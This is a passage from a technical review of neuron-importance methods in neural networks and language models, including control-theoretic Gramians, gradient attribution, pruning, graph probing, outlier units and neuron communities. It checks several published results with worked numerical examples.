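$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} A^i B B^\top (A^\top)^i, \qquad Q = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (A^\top)^i C^\top C A^i.$$

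As *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains, $P$ captures how much energy from the input reaches each part of the state. $Q$ captures how much output a given state later produces. The square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$ are the Hankel singular values. In balanced truncation, engineers simplify a system by discarding the directions with the smallest Hankel singular values.

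A system with a single state variable shows why the two Gramians should be used together. If $A=a$, $B=b$ and $C=c$ are scalars, then $P=b^2/(1-a^2)$, $Q=c^2/(1-a^2)$ and the Hankel singular value is $\sqrt{PQ}=|bc|/(1-a^2)$. Measuring the state in units ten times smaller makes $b$ ten times larger and $c$ ten times smaller, so $P$ grows by a factor of 100 and $Q$ shrinks by the same factor, although the system hasn't changed. The product $PQ$ stays the same, and so does the Hankel singular value.

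### Moon's importance score

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies these ideas to feedforward networks, one input at a time:

1. Run the network on an input $x^*$ and stack the activations of all hidden layers into one vector $h$.
2. Compute two Jacobians at this input, $B=\partial h/\partial x$ and $C=\partial y/\partial h$. Only the last hidden layer feeds the output directly, so $C$ is zero for all earlier layers.
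3. Set $A=0$, because nothing in the network recurs. The Gramians reduce to $W_C=BB^\top$ and $W_O=C^\top C$.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ of $W_C W_O$. The vectors are called modes, and $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ are the Hankel singular values.
5. Score neuron $j$ by its share in the modes, $\mathrm{Imp}(j)=\sum_i \sigma_i^{\alpha} v_{i,j}^2$. Both worked examples use $\alpha=1$.

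The first example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At $x^*=0.5$, the Jacobians are

$$B \approx (0.740,\,-0.238,\,0.464,\,0.073)^\top, \qquad C \approx (0,\,0,\,0.689,\,-0.438).$$

Moon finds a single active mode with $\sigma_1\approx0.288$ and scores of 0.191, 0.020, 0.075 and 0.002. He concludes that the first neuron of the first layer dominates and that the ranking is consistent with both controllability and observability.

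But the ranking doesn't depend on observability at all. Since the input and the output are single numbers, $CB$ is a number too, and

$$W_C W_O\,B = B\,(B^\top C^\top)(C B) = (CB)^2\,B.$$

The only active mode is therefore proportional to $B$ for any $C$ with $CB \neq 0$. Squaring the entries of $B$ and dividing by the sum of the squares gives shares of 0.66, 0.07, 0.26 and 0.01. Dividing the published scores by their total gives the same shares. The output affects the scores only through $\sigma_1$, which multiplies all four equally.

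If we set the weight between the third neuron and the output to zero, this neuron can no longer influence the output, because it is in the last hidden layer. But its share of the importance stays at 0.26, and the fourth neuron's share stays at 0.01 even though it now carries the entire signal.

With several inputs, the Hankel singular values are the singular values of $CB$, the Jacobian of the whole network, and each mode has the form $v_i=Bu_i$, where $u_i$ is the corresponding input direction. The output now plays a small role because it helps determine $u_i$, but each neuron's score still measures only how much the neuron responds when the input moves in that direction. The formula holds in Moon's second example, which has two inputs, six hidden neurons and two outputs. Computing $Bu_1$ from the example's Jacobians reproduces the published dominant mode to within rounding.

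Moon also moves the second network to an input of $(-2,-2)$, where many neurons are nearly flat, and reports that $\sigma_1$ drops from 0.198 to 0.060. Recomputing from the published weights gives about 0.033. It also gives the first neuron a controllability of 0.002 at this input, not the 0.110 in the paper, and the third neuron is now the most controllable. The corrected values still support the general point that saturated neurons pass on less, but not the paper's account of which neurons take over.

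### The missing factor and gradient attribution

Repairing the score requires the total derivative of the output with respect to each neuron, which includes all the paths through later layers. Putting these derivatives into $C$ is not enough, because the mode would still be proportional to $B$. Each neuron's two factors have to be multiplied:

$$s_j = \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{dy}{dh_j}.$$

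The table applies this to the first example. The last column shows how far the output falls from 0.144 when the neuron's activation is set to zero, an ablation test that the paper doesn't include.

| Neuron | $B_j$ | Moon's share | $dy/dh_j$ | $s_j$ | Drop when silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0.66 | 0.270 | 0.200 | 0.073 |
| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | 0.07 | −0.370 | 0.088 | 0.009 |
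| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.26 | 0.689 | 0.320 | 0.132 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | 0.01 | −0.438 | −0.032 | 0.014 |

Silencing the first neuron of layer 2 does the most damage, almost twice as much as silencing the supposedly dominant one. The product $s_j$ gets this right. It also has a clear meaning. Each layer's products sum to 0.288, the derivative of the output with respect to the input, because every path crosses each layer once. If the first neuron is frozen at its current value and the input increases slightly, the output responds at a rate of 0.288 − 0.200 = 0.088. (Adding up products from both layers would count every path twice.)

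The product still ranks the last two neurons in the wrong order for ablation, because it predicts the effect of freezing a neuron while the input changes, not the effect of removing it. Gradient attribution addresses removal. To estimate what happens when activation $a_j$ is replaced by a baseline value $a_j^0$, it uses

$$(a_j-a_j^0)\,\frac{dy}{dh_j}.$$

With a baseline of zero, this gives 0.084, 0.009, 0.145 and 0.014, close to the measured drops and in the right order. The two formulas share the same observability factor and differ only in how far they assume the neuron moves. If the baseline is the activation on a slightly different input, they agree. Control theory therefore leads to a version of gradient attribution here, not to a new kind of evidence. (Attribution can also score the edges of a whole computation graph, which needs its own tests against known circuits.)

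The product also does not depend on the scale of a neuron's activation. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling multiplies the neuron's controllability in Moon's method by 100 and can raise its rank, but it does not change $s_j$.

### From four neurons to language models

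Moon's two examples have four and six hidden neurons. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, work with larger networks and avoid the zeros in $C$ by computing the output's Jacobian separately at every hidden layer. They also replace $BB^\top$ with the covariance of the activations over a dataset, so controllability means how much a direction varies on real inputs. With $G_c$ for this covariance and $G_o$ for the average of $J^\top J$ over samples, where $J$ is the output's Jacobian at that layer, they form

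$$G_c^{1/2}\,G_o\,G_c^{1/2}$$

and count how many of its eigenvalues are needed to reach 99.99% of their sum.

In an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, covariance alone kept 998 of 1,024 directions, the output Jacobian alone kept 661, and the combination kept 277. The data excites almost every direction, but few of them matter much to the output. The count of 10 for the last layer is less informative, because a Jacobian with ten outputs has rank at most 10. Hamadouche and Hussain then trained a new network with these smaller widths, which reached 95.45% accuracy, compared with 96.60% for the original. On CIFAR-10, reducing the number of hidden neurons from 4,608 to 1,339 left accuracy at about 54.4%.

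Training a new network tests whether its size is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the discarded directions were unimportant in the old network. One could test the directions themselves on the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where ten MLP directions are known to carry the answer. If the combined matrix identifies the important directions, its ten strongest should span nearly the same space as those ten.

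Control theory fits more naturally where a network has a real recurrent state. Mamba2 is a family of language models that carry such a state from token to token, with separate learned rules for writing to it and reading from it. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, score each channel of the state by the average of

$$H_{t,i}^2\,C_{t,i}^2,$$

where $H_{t,i}$ is the channel's value at token $t$ and $C_{t,i}$ the strength with which the model reads it. They then delete the channels with the lowest scores. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they compared the product with each factor alone. The figures below are perplexities on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error that was 13.17 before any deletion.

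| Channels ranked by | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |
| Controllability only | 14.56 | 16.71 | 2,158 |
| Observability only | 16.16 | 19.83 | 33.12 |
| Random choice | 17.77 | 30.14 | 64.21 |

This is the clearest evidence that both factors matter, although controllability alone does almost as well until 90% of the channels are removed. Menezes and Kyrillidis show that the score is proportional to the squared error that deleting a channel causes in the state's immediate output, which explains why it works. The score estimates the local effect of an ablation, and they test it by ablating channels.

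The comparison with gradients is less clear. A gradient-based method did better at 50% (13.94) but failed at 70% (4,255). However, it computed its scores once for the whole model, while Menezes and Kyrillidis recomputed theirs after pruning each layer, so the difference may come from the procedure rather than the scores. The experiments also used a single random seed.

Their largest model has 2.7 billion parameters. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) continues work on this architecture and estimates Gramians from just four sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most of this work aims at compression, but *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) proposes using the same tools to interpret Mamba models.

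For transformers, researchers have mostly used linear approximations across layers. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fits a small linear model to the last token's state and compares its predictions with the measured effects of interventions at different layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) samples 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and finds them well aligned. The prompts were on related subjects, such as dogs, so the Jacobians may differ more between unrelated texts.

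### How far neuron effects are linear

All of these scores rely on derivatives or local estimates, which may fail for larger changes. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured the effects of larger changes directly. They gave language models factual questions with one-word answers, shifted the activation of one MLP neuron at a time, and recorded the probability of the correct word. They called a neuron linear if, for shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95.

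By this standard, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons were linear in four Llama models and two older BERT models, but only 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B. However, the standard is lenient. The curve $e^{x/2}$ correlates at about 0.97 with a straight line over the same range, even though it is seven times steeper at one end than at the other. A neuron can therefore pass the test even if its gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large shift.

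Zhao and colleagues also shifted several neurons at once, each in the direction that should make the correct word more likely. For shifts of up to 0.5, the sum of the single-neuron predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual change, even with 4,096 neurons. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation in Llama2-7B fell but stayed above 0.5. A high correlation is a weaker result than additivity, because it can occur even if the predicted total is several times too large. Comparing the sizes of the predicted and measured changes would be a better test of additivity.

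The ordinary gradient predicted the size of a neuron's effect well, with an average correlation of 0.96 between absolute values. Its sign was often wrong, so Zhao and colleagues multiplied it by the sign of the neuron's activation. This changed the correlation with the measured slopes from −0.89 to almost 1 in the smaller BERT model, and from 0.30 to 0.81 in Llama2-7B.

This correction is puzzling because, for a small additive shift, the slope is the gradient by definition, whatever the activation's sign. The Taylor expansion they use to explain the linearity implies the same. The correction would make sense if the intervention had changed the activation's magnitude, so that "increasing" a negative activation made it more negative. Until someone resolves this, the result is stronger evidence that a gradient's size measures how much a neuron matters than that its sign shows which way to change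 its activation.

### Neurons that gradients miss

Some neurons have a large effect only when strongly perturbed. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes a neuron's leverage, or how readily it changes the model's state or an attribution score, from its reach, or how much it can change the model's behaviour while the text stays coherent.

In each experiment, Liu adds a multiple $t$ of one neuron's output weight vector $v$ to the residual stream $r$. Because normalisation discards the stream's length, what counts is how far the stream has turned towards $v$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $r$ at first, as it nearly always was, the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and $v$ satisfies

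$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

So $g$ is the length of the added vector relative to the stream.

One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B can make the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. The model still adds below a cosine of about 0.3, multiplies above it, and produces broken output near 0.84. The usable range corresponds to an added vector about 0.3 to 1.5 times as long as the stream. Outside this range, the neuron would seem either to have no effect or only to disrupt the output, so an experiment that tests a single strength can easily misjudge it.

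The upper limit is fairly consistent across models. Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of six models, and in the five Qwen and Llama models the output broke down at an average $g$ of 1.37 to 1.65. In Gemma-3 it broke down at 0.31, which Liu attributes to a residual stream dominated by a single direction. The lower limit depends on the behaviour and has to be measured. As Liu acknowledges, control is possible between the two limits almost by definition, so the rule has empirical content only in predicting where the limits fall.

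Gradients failed to find these neurons. A neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested, yet its gradient ranked in the bottom few percent. The gradient also put the multiplication neuron last in a pool of 61. To second order, a dose changes the score for a behaviour by

$$\Delta M \approx \alpha t + \tfrac12 \beta t^2.$$

The gradient measures only $\alpha$, which is close to zero for the multiplication neuron, whose effect comes from the curvature $\beta$. But ranking neurons by curvature is also unreliable. In a scan of 200 neurons in a Qwen model, some of the neurons selected this way had no effect when dosed.

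Part of the failure may arise because the gradient describes the next token, while the switch to multiplication develops over several tokens. Liu makes the claim only for next-token gradients, not for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path. The result is also compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues. They perturbed random neurons by modest amounts and found mostly linear responses, whereas Liu selected neurons that act as switches and perturbed them much more strongly.

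Changing a neuron's activation by a large amount shows what the neuron can do, but not whether the model normally uses it that way. When the change is large enough to switch the output language, the neuron contributes a vector about a third as long as the entire residual stream, which may never happen on ordinary text. Showing that this neuron belongs to the circuit that chooses the language would require silencing it on prompts that the model answers in Chinese without intervention.

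## Graph measures of neuron importance: strength, hubs and communities

Graph measures rate a neuron by its connections to other neurons, on the assumption that well-connected neurons matter most. The scores from control theory instead use the signal that passes through the neuron. How well graph measures work depends on whether the connections are trained weights, correlations between activations or joint contributions to a prediction.

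### Strength in the weight graph

The simplest measure in a weight graph is node strength. La Malfa and colleagues define it as the sum of all weights that enter or leave neuron $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_i w_{ki} + \sum_j w_{jk}.$$

The first sum covers the incoming weights and the second the outgoing ones. In their MNIST classifiers, the distributions of single weights hardly differed between accurate and inaccurate networks, but the distributions of strength did. In fully connected networks that started with small weights, strengths were close to zero early in training. In the accurate networks, they had spread out, and few neurons remained near zero. But among networks that started with much larger weights, the most accurate had an unusually narrow spread of strengths. A wide distribution of strength is therefore a sign of accuracy only for some starting weights.

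La Malfa and colleagues suggest that a neuron with unusually high strength may carry a large part of the relevant information, and that one with a weak signal could be pruned. The second suggestion is risky because positive and negative weights cancel in the sum. In the tanh fold, the two neurons have incoming weights of +1 and −1 and outgoing weights of +1, so their strengths are 2 and 0. Pruning the second would destroy the fold, even though the two neurons play mirror-image roles. (Strength also changes when one rescales a ReLU neuron's weights without changing what the network computes.)

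### Graphs of the training process

A sequence of weight graphs can show how a network changes during training. In *Leveraging the Graph Structure of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Vahedian, Li and colleagues (2022) build one graph per epoch for image classifiers. To keep the graphs small, they make each convolutional filter a single node and set the weight of each edge to the size of the network weights between the two filters. They then compute each node's weighted degree, which is the sum of its edge weights, and its eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes connected to other central nodes. They summarise these values in each epoch with five statistics, such as the mean and skewness.

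A classifier trained on these summaries from fewer than ten epochs predicted with 80–95% accuracy whether a network would end up above or below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 40% test accuracy, and the networks ranged from about 5% to 90%. For ResNet-44, classification using degree statistics was 95% accurate, compared with 74% for the best method using the last layer's weights directly. A tougher baseline would be the accuracy each network had already reached in those epochs, since many of the failures may be obvious by then.

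Jiang, Pedapati and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Capacitance*, do include learning curves in their comparison. They turn the graph inside out, so that each trained weight becomes a node. Two weights in neighbouring layers share an edge if they meet at a neuron, and the strength of the edge is the second derivative

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j},$$

where $C$ is the training error. It describes how a change in one weight alters the gradient that updates the other, so training becomes a dynamical process on this graph. From a measure of resilience in ecological and other networks, they take a single number for the whole graph:

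$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i^{\,\mathrm{out}}\,d_i^{\,\mathrm{in}}}{\sum_i d_i^{\,\mathrm{in}}}.$$

Here $d_i^{\,\mathrm{in}}$ and $d_i^{\,\mathrm{out}}$ are the sums of the edges into and out of node $i$. Jiang and colleagues call this number neural capacitance and prove that it is zero in a converged ReLU network.

They use this to choose among 17 pre-trained image models for a new task. Computing $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for a full model would take too much computation, so they attach a small stack of layers with frozen random weights and compute it there. They fine-tune each model for a few epochs, fit a line to validation accuracy against $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$, and use the line's value at $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=0$ as the predicted accuracy. After five epochs on CIFAR-10, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the final ranking, compared with 0.86 for using the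 best accuracy so far. On CIFAR-100 the correlations were 0.77 and 0.55, but after ten epochs both methods reached 0.80.

$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ reaches 0 when a model converges, whether the model is good or bad, so its final value does not indicate the model's quality. The prediction depends on how accuracy rises as $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ falls. Because $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ shrinks along with the error gradients, the natural control would be to extrapolate accuracy to a gradient of zero in the same way. If that worked equally well, the graph would be unnecessary. Neither neural capacitance nor the summaries of Vahedian and colleagues identify important neurons, because both reduce the graph to a few numbers about the whole network.

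### Graph probing

Co-activation graphs return to individual units. If $H_{i,k}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at token $k$ and $\bar H_i$ its average over the text, the correlation that Zheng and colleagues use as the edge between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (H_{i,k}-\bar H_i)(H_{j,k}-\bar H_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (H_{i,k}-\bar H_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (H_{j,k}-\bar H_j)^2}}.$$

Because these units are residual-stream coordinates rather than neurons, the graph depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, so the graph gains an edge even though the model's behaviour is the same.

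A graph probe is a small model that takes all the entries of this matrix and predicts a property of the text. The linear version multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat p = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,a_{ij}.$$

A second version adds a hidden layer of 32 neurons. The main target $p$ is perplexity, the exponential of the language model's average loss per token. Zheng and colleagues collected about 10,000 texts per model family, trained the probes on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity across the test texts that a probe accounts for.

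| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, hidden layer | Graph, linear | Graph, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Removing the weakest 90% of edges barely reduced these scores, and with only 1% of edges left, $R^2$ was still above 0.6. Zheng and colleagues therefore used sparse graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, where the best $R^2$ exceeded 0.91. Middle layers gave the best predictions in the three small models.

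Building the graph requires running the model on the text, which already gives the perplexity, so predicting perplexity from the graph is useful only as evidence about what the correlations contain. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the correlations contain far more information about performance than activations do.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The graph is computed entirely from activations, so it can't contain more information than the full set of activations. The comparison between the two probes therefore depends on which summary of the activations the activation probe received. Zheng and colleagues label this baseline "average activation" in a second experiment, where the probes predicted the year of an artwork or the location of a place, but they don't specify the input for perplexity. If it was also an average over tokens, the two probes had almost complementary information,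 because computing a correlation removes each coordinate's average, while averaging discards how the coordinates vary together.

The two probes' inputs also differ greatly in size. For Pythia-160M, the average activation has 768 numbers, while the correlation matrix has 768 times as many entries, about half of them duplicates. The linear graph probe has far more weights than the 8,353 graphs it was trained on. Its success on new texts rules out pure memorisation, but a comparison with a probe given only 768 numbers doesn't show that correlations are especially informative. To test that, one could also give the activation probe the spread of each coordinate, or many nonlinear functions of the activations.

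A more direct control would follow the definition of perplexity, which is computed from the average loss per token. A small nonlinear probe could estimate the loss from the state at each token, and averaging those estimates would give a prediction for the text. The baseline may instead have averaged the activations first, which discards information that a nonlinear probe could have used. If the token-by-token probe also reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, there would be no reason to attribute the information about perplexity to the relations between coordinates.

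Text length is another possible shortcut. The longest texts were four times as long as the shortest, and a model usually predicts later tokens better because it has more context. Correlations between unrelated series are also noisier in short texts. For independent values, their typical size is about $1/\sqrt{256}\approx0.06$ at 256 tokens and 0.03 at 1,024. A nonlinear probe could therefore estimate the length from the graph and use it to help predict perplexity. Using texts of equal length would prevent this.

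The graphs reflect the text. Zheng and colleagues trained a system to match graphs from two different models when both were given the same passage. For Pythia and Qwen2.5, a true match scored higher than a false one about 87% of the time. The gap between graphs and activations was also much smaller for facts about places than for perplexity. In Pythia-160M, the nonlinear probes for these facts reached an $R^2$ of 0.66 and 0.58.

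Zheng and colleagues trained probes to tell true from false answers to 817 questions. Using graphs instead of activations at the last token improved the probes' accuracy by up to 9.73%. But the model only read answers it was given, so the test doesn't show that the graph changes when a model makes something up.

### What happens without the hubs

Probes can show that information is readable from a model without showing that the model uses it. To address this, Zheng and colleagues looked for hubs, the coordinates with the highest degree. They averaged the graphs of many texts for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 strongest hubs. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in every text. They call this stable core a default network, by analogy with the brain's resting activity.

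They then set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In the smallest model, 1% is about 9 coordinates, and in the largest about 51. Random choices lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while choosing the most active coordinates lowered it by at least 20%. Choosing the hubs had the largest effect:

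| Qwen2.5 model | Drop in accuracy without the hubs |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.4% |
| 1.5B | 57.5% |
| 3B | 61.6% |
| 7B | 66.6% |
| 14B | 69.8% |

Zheng and colleagues don't state whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but they are almost certainly shares. In another of their experiments, removing the quarter of coordinates with the lowest degree from the 1.5B model lowered its accuracy by 11.73% to just over 51%. If the drops are shares, the model started at about 58%, and losing 57.5% of that leaves about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four answers. If they are percentage points, it started at about 63% and ended near 5%, far below guessing.

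The drop probably grows with model size because the larger models were more accurate before the intervention. A model that falls to 25% accuracy loses a larger share of its accuracy if it started higher. Drops of 45.4% and 69.8% correspond to starting accuracies of about 46% and 83%, which are plausible scores for the smallest and largest model. All five models probably ended up guessing, so we can learn little from the drops about how much each model depends on its hubs.

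The experiment shows that the selected coordinates matter much more than random ones, but it doesn't establish that their connections are the reason. Setting a coordinate to zero removes its value along with its correlations, and the model might depend on the value for reasons unrelated to the graph.

### Extreme activations as a rival explanation

Language models have a few coordinates that take extremely large values, often at particular tokens. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies of such outliers, including one from 2024 that found very large activations at fixed positions across layers. These outliers could produce both the hubs and the collapse.

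A single token can dominate a correlation. If two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 over 500 tokens, but both have a value of 100 at the first token, their correlation rises from about 0 to 0.95. A third such coordinate with a value of only 10 at that token would have a correlation of 0.40 with either of them. The formula used by Zheng and colleagues includes the first token. If that token has extreme values in the same coordinates each time, those coordinates will be hubs in every text.

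The same example suggests one reason hubs might do more damage than the most active coordinates. The value of 100 raises a coordinate's average absolute activation only from 0.8 to 1.0, so a ranking by average activity could leave it out, while a ranking by correlation would put it near the top. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many coordinates their two selections shared.

Zeroing such a coordinate could disable a model without removing any information about the question. The normalisation step before each component divides the stream by its root-mean-square size. If 895 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100, the root-mean-square size is about 3.5. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces it to about 1, so the others are about 3.5 times larger when they reach the next component. Outliers may also affect attention, according to another study that Qin and colleagues cite.

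Qin and colleagues provide direct evidence that masking a few units can make a model fail. They add noise to the input, rank units by how much their activations change, and mask the top units one by one until perplexity has risen tenfold. In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 units. It took 3, 11, 5, 10 and 4 units in the instruction-tuned versions of the five Qwen2.5 sizes that Zheng and colleagues tested. Masking three units in the smallest of these raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18 to 1.8 million. For each model, the method found the same units in texts on different subjects and in different languages.

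Most of these units are outputs of an MLP's final weight matrix, so they are also coordinates of the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. They occur mainly in the outer layers, while Zheng and colleagues intervened in the middle layers. The two findings are compatible because a coordinate that receives a huge value in layer 2 may still have it in layer 12.

Qin and colleagues say their critical units are not "scale outliers", because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but a unit can have an extreme value at any precision. They also ranked units by absolute changes, which favours units with large activations. However, ranking units by activation magnitude did not find the critical set in three models with about 70 billion parameters. This is evidence that the critical units are not simply the most active ones, unless the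 extreme values occur at only a few tokens and the ranking averaged them out.

The critical units also work jointly. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, masking any three of the four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. Removing one unit at a time would therefore not have identified any of them.

Some of the hubs are probably outlier coordinates, but this has not been proven. The first step would be to compare the list of hubs with the list of outlier coordinates. Recomputing the correlations without the most extreme tokens would show whether the hubs depend on those tokens. Another test would be to set each hub to its usual value at that position instead of zero. If accuracy recovered, the model would depend on the hub's constant value rather than on information it carries about the question.

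Claims of functional specialisation need different controls. Zheng and colleagues fixed individual coordinates in Qwen2.5-0.5B at values from −2 to 2. Fixing one coordinate in layer 12, which they call a "STEM neuron", changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in social science. However, any disturbance may change more answers on questions where the model is less certain. A sweep over hundreds of coordinates will also produce some extreme ratios by chance, so the ratio should be checked on new questions and against coordinates with a similar overall effect.

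### Functional networks from independent components

A correlation graph describes pairs of units. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for whole patterns of units that vary together. Its standard illustration is a room with several speakers and several microphones. Each microphone records a mixture, and ICA recovers the voices by looking for signals that are as statistically independent as possible. In matrix form,

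$$X = AS,$$

where $X$ contains the recordings, $S$ the independent sources and $A$ the strength with which each source appears in each recording.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, apply this to the outputs of all the MLPs in a language model, treating each output coordinate as a microphone and each token as a time step. For each source, they call the set of coordinates with the largest entries in $A$ a functional network. As in the other two studies, these are coordinates written to the residual stream, not neurons inside the MLP.

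To test whether the networks recur, Liu and colleagues decomposed groups of 100 texts jointly to obtain ten template networks, and then decomposed another 100 texts one by one. They counted two networks as a match when the shared coordinates made up more than 20% of the coordinates in the two networks combined, counting each shared coordinate once. Two networks of 100 coordinates each must therefore share at least 34 to match. Random networks that each contain 2% of the coordinates would overlap by only about 1%, so the criterion is well above chance.

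Across news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, the total number of matches fell from 2,716 in GPT-2 to 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. In ChatGLM3-6B, most templates had no match for most kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few for them. The same counts would also result if larger models had no stable networks of this kind. Repeating the analysis with more components and longer texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

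Rotating the coordinates by a matrix $R$ turns the data into $RX = (RA)S$. This changes which coordinates belong to each network but leaves the sources the same. It is therefore safer to study a source's time course than the list of coordinates that Liu and colleagues visualise.

Coordinates with larger activations are also more likely to pass the threshold, because multiplying a coordinate's activations by ten multiplies its entries in $A$ by ten. Liu and colleagues found most members of their networks in the deeper layers, which could be partly an effect of scale, since activations often grow with depth. Rescaling all coordinates to the same variance before the analysis would show whether the deeper layers still dominate.

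Liu and colleagues also report that masking key networks, usually with less than 2% of the units, significantly impaired the models, and that keeping a selection of networks with less than a tenth of the units was enough to match the original performance. Because removing a few outlier units can disable a model, the first result needs a comparison with masking equally active units outside the networks. The second result is harder to explain by outliers alone, because keeping them would prevent a collapse but would not by itself preserve the model's abilities.

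### Communities of neurons with a shared effect

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) draws an edge between two neurons if both repeatedly contribute to the same predictions, whether or not their activations are correlated. The units are the neurons inside the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, so the axes are not arbitrary. The method has four steps.

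1. Run the model on a text and score each neuron at the last token. The score is the size of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's preferred next word, $|h_j\,\partial\log p/\partial h_j|$. This is gradient attribution with a baseline of zero. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Repeat for ten million texts and count how often each pair of neurons appears together. Connect pairs that do so much more often than their individual frequencies predict.
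3. Divide the graph into communities, groups with many connections inside and few to the outside. Do this at six levels of detail and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test each community by ablation on new texts.

The correction in the second step matters because some neurons are active contributors almost everywhere. Two neurons that each appear in 10,000 of ten million texts would appear together about 10 times by chance, so 100 joint appearances would be remarkable. If each appeared in a million texts, they would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, and another 90 would be negligible. Shilov and colleagues also set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were among the top contributors in more than 20% of texts.

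The ablations measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. A community passes on a given text if three conditions hold for some selection of the layers it spans:

- Removing the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the community and the always-on neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

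If the model was certain of a word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability has fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 82%. The second condition guards against the case where the layers are irrelevant to the prediction, since any group of neurons would then seem sufficient to replace them.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six changed the prediction by a median of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, changed it by 0.053. Shilov and colleagues also found that 99.7% of the texts on which the full community passed the tests ended in "an", so the community is specific to this situation.

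Removing all the neurons in these layers except the four that are always on did less harm (median change 3.15) than removing only the six. This may be because many of the other neurons promote words that would be wrong after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons behind "an" partly replace each other. On 100 texts that had passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of these neurons while leaving out the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers. Keeping only the layer 14 neuron reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing any one of the six from the full community, including that neuron, made almost no difference. In another community, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing them one at a time would therefore place that neuron high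 but miss the six behind "an".

### How much the communities cover

For 10.3% of new texts, at least one community explained the contribution of at least one layer. For 3.3%, a single community did so in at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues try different communities and selections of layers on each text, so some successes could be due to chance. To check this, they repeated the tests after shuffling neurons between communities within each layer. In this comparison, which used one million texts to build the communities, the real communities covered 9.94% of texts and the shuffled communities covered 2.91%.

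In the same comparison, when Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by the size of their activations alone, the resulting communities covered 2.72%, slightly less than the shuffled communities, which still consisted of neurons chosen with gradients. Using gradients alone gave 6.31%. This doesn't directly test correlations between activations, but it gives reason for caution about any method that groups units without considering their effect on the output.

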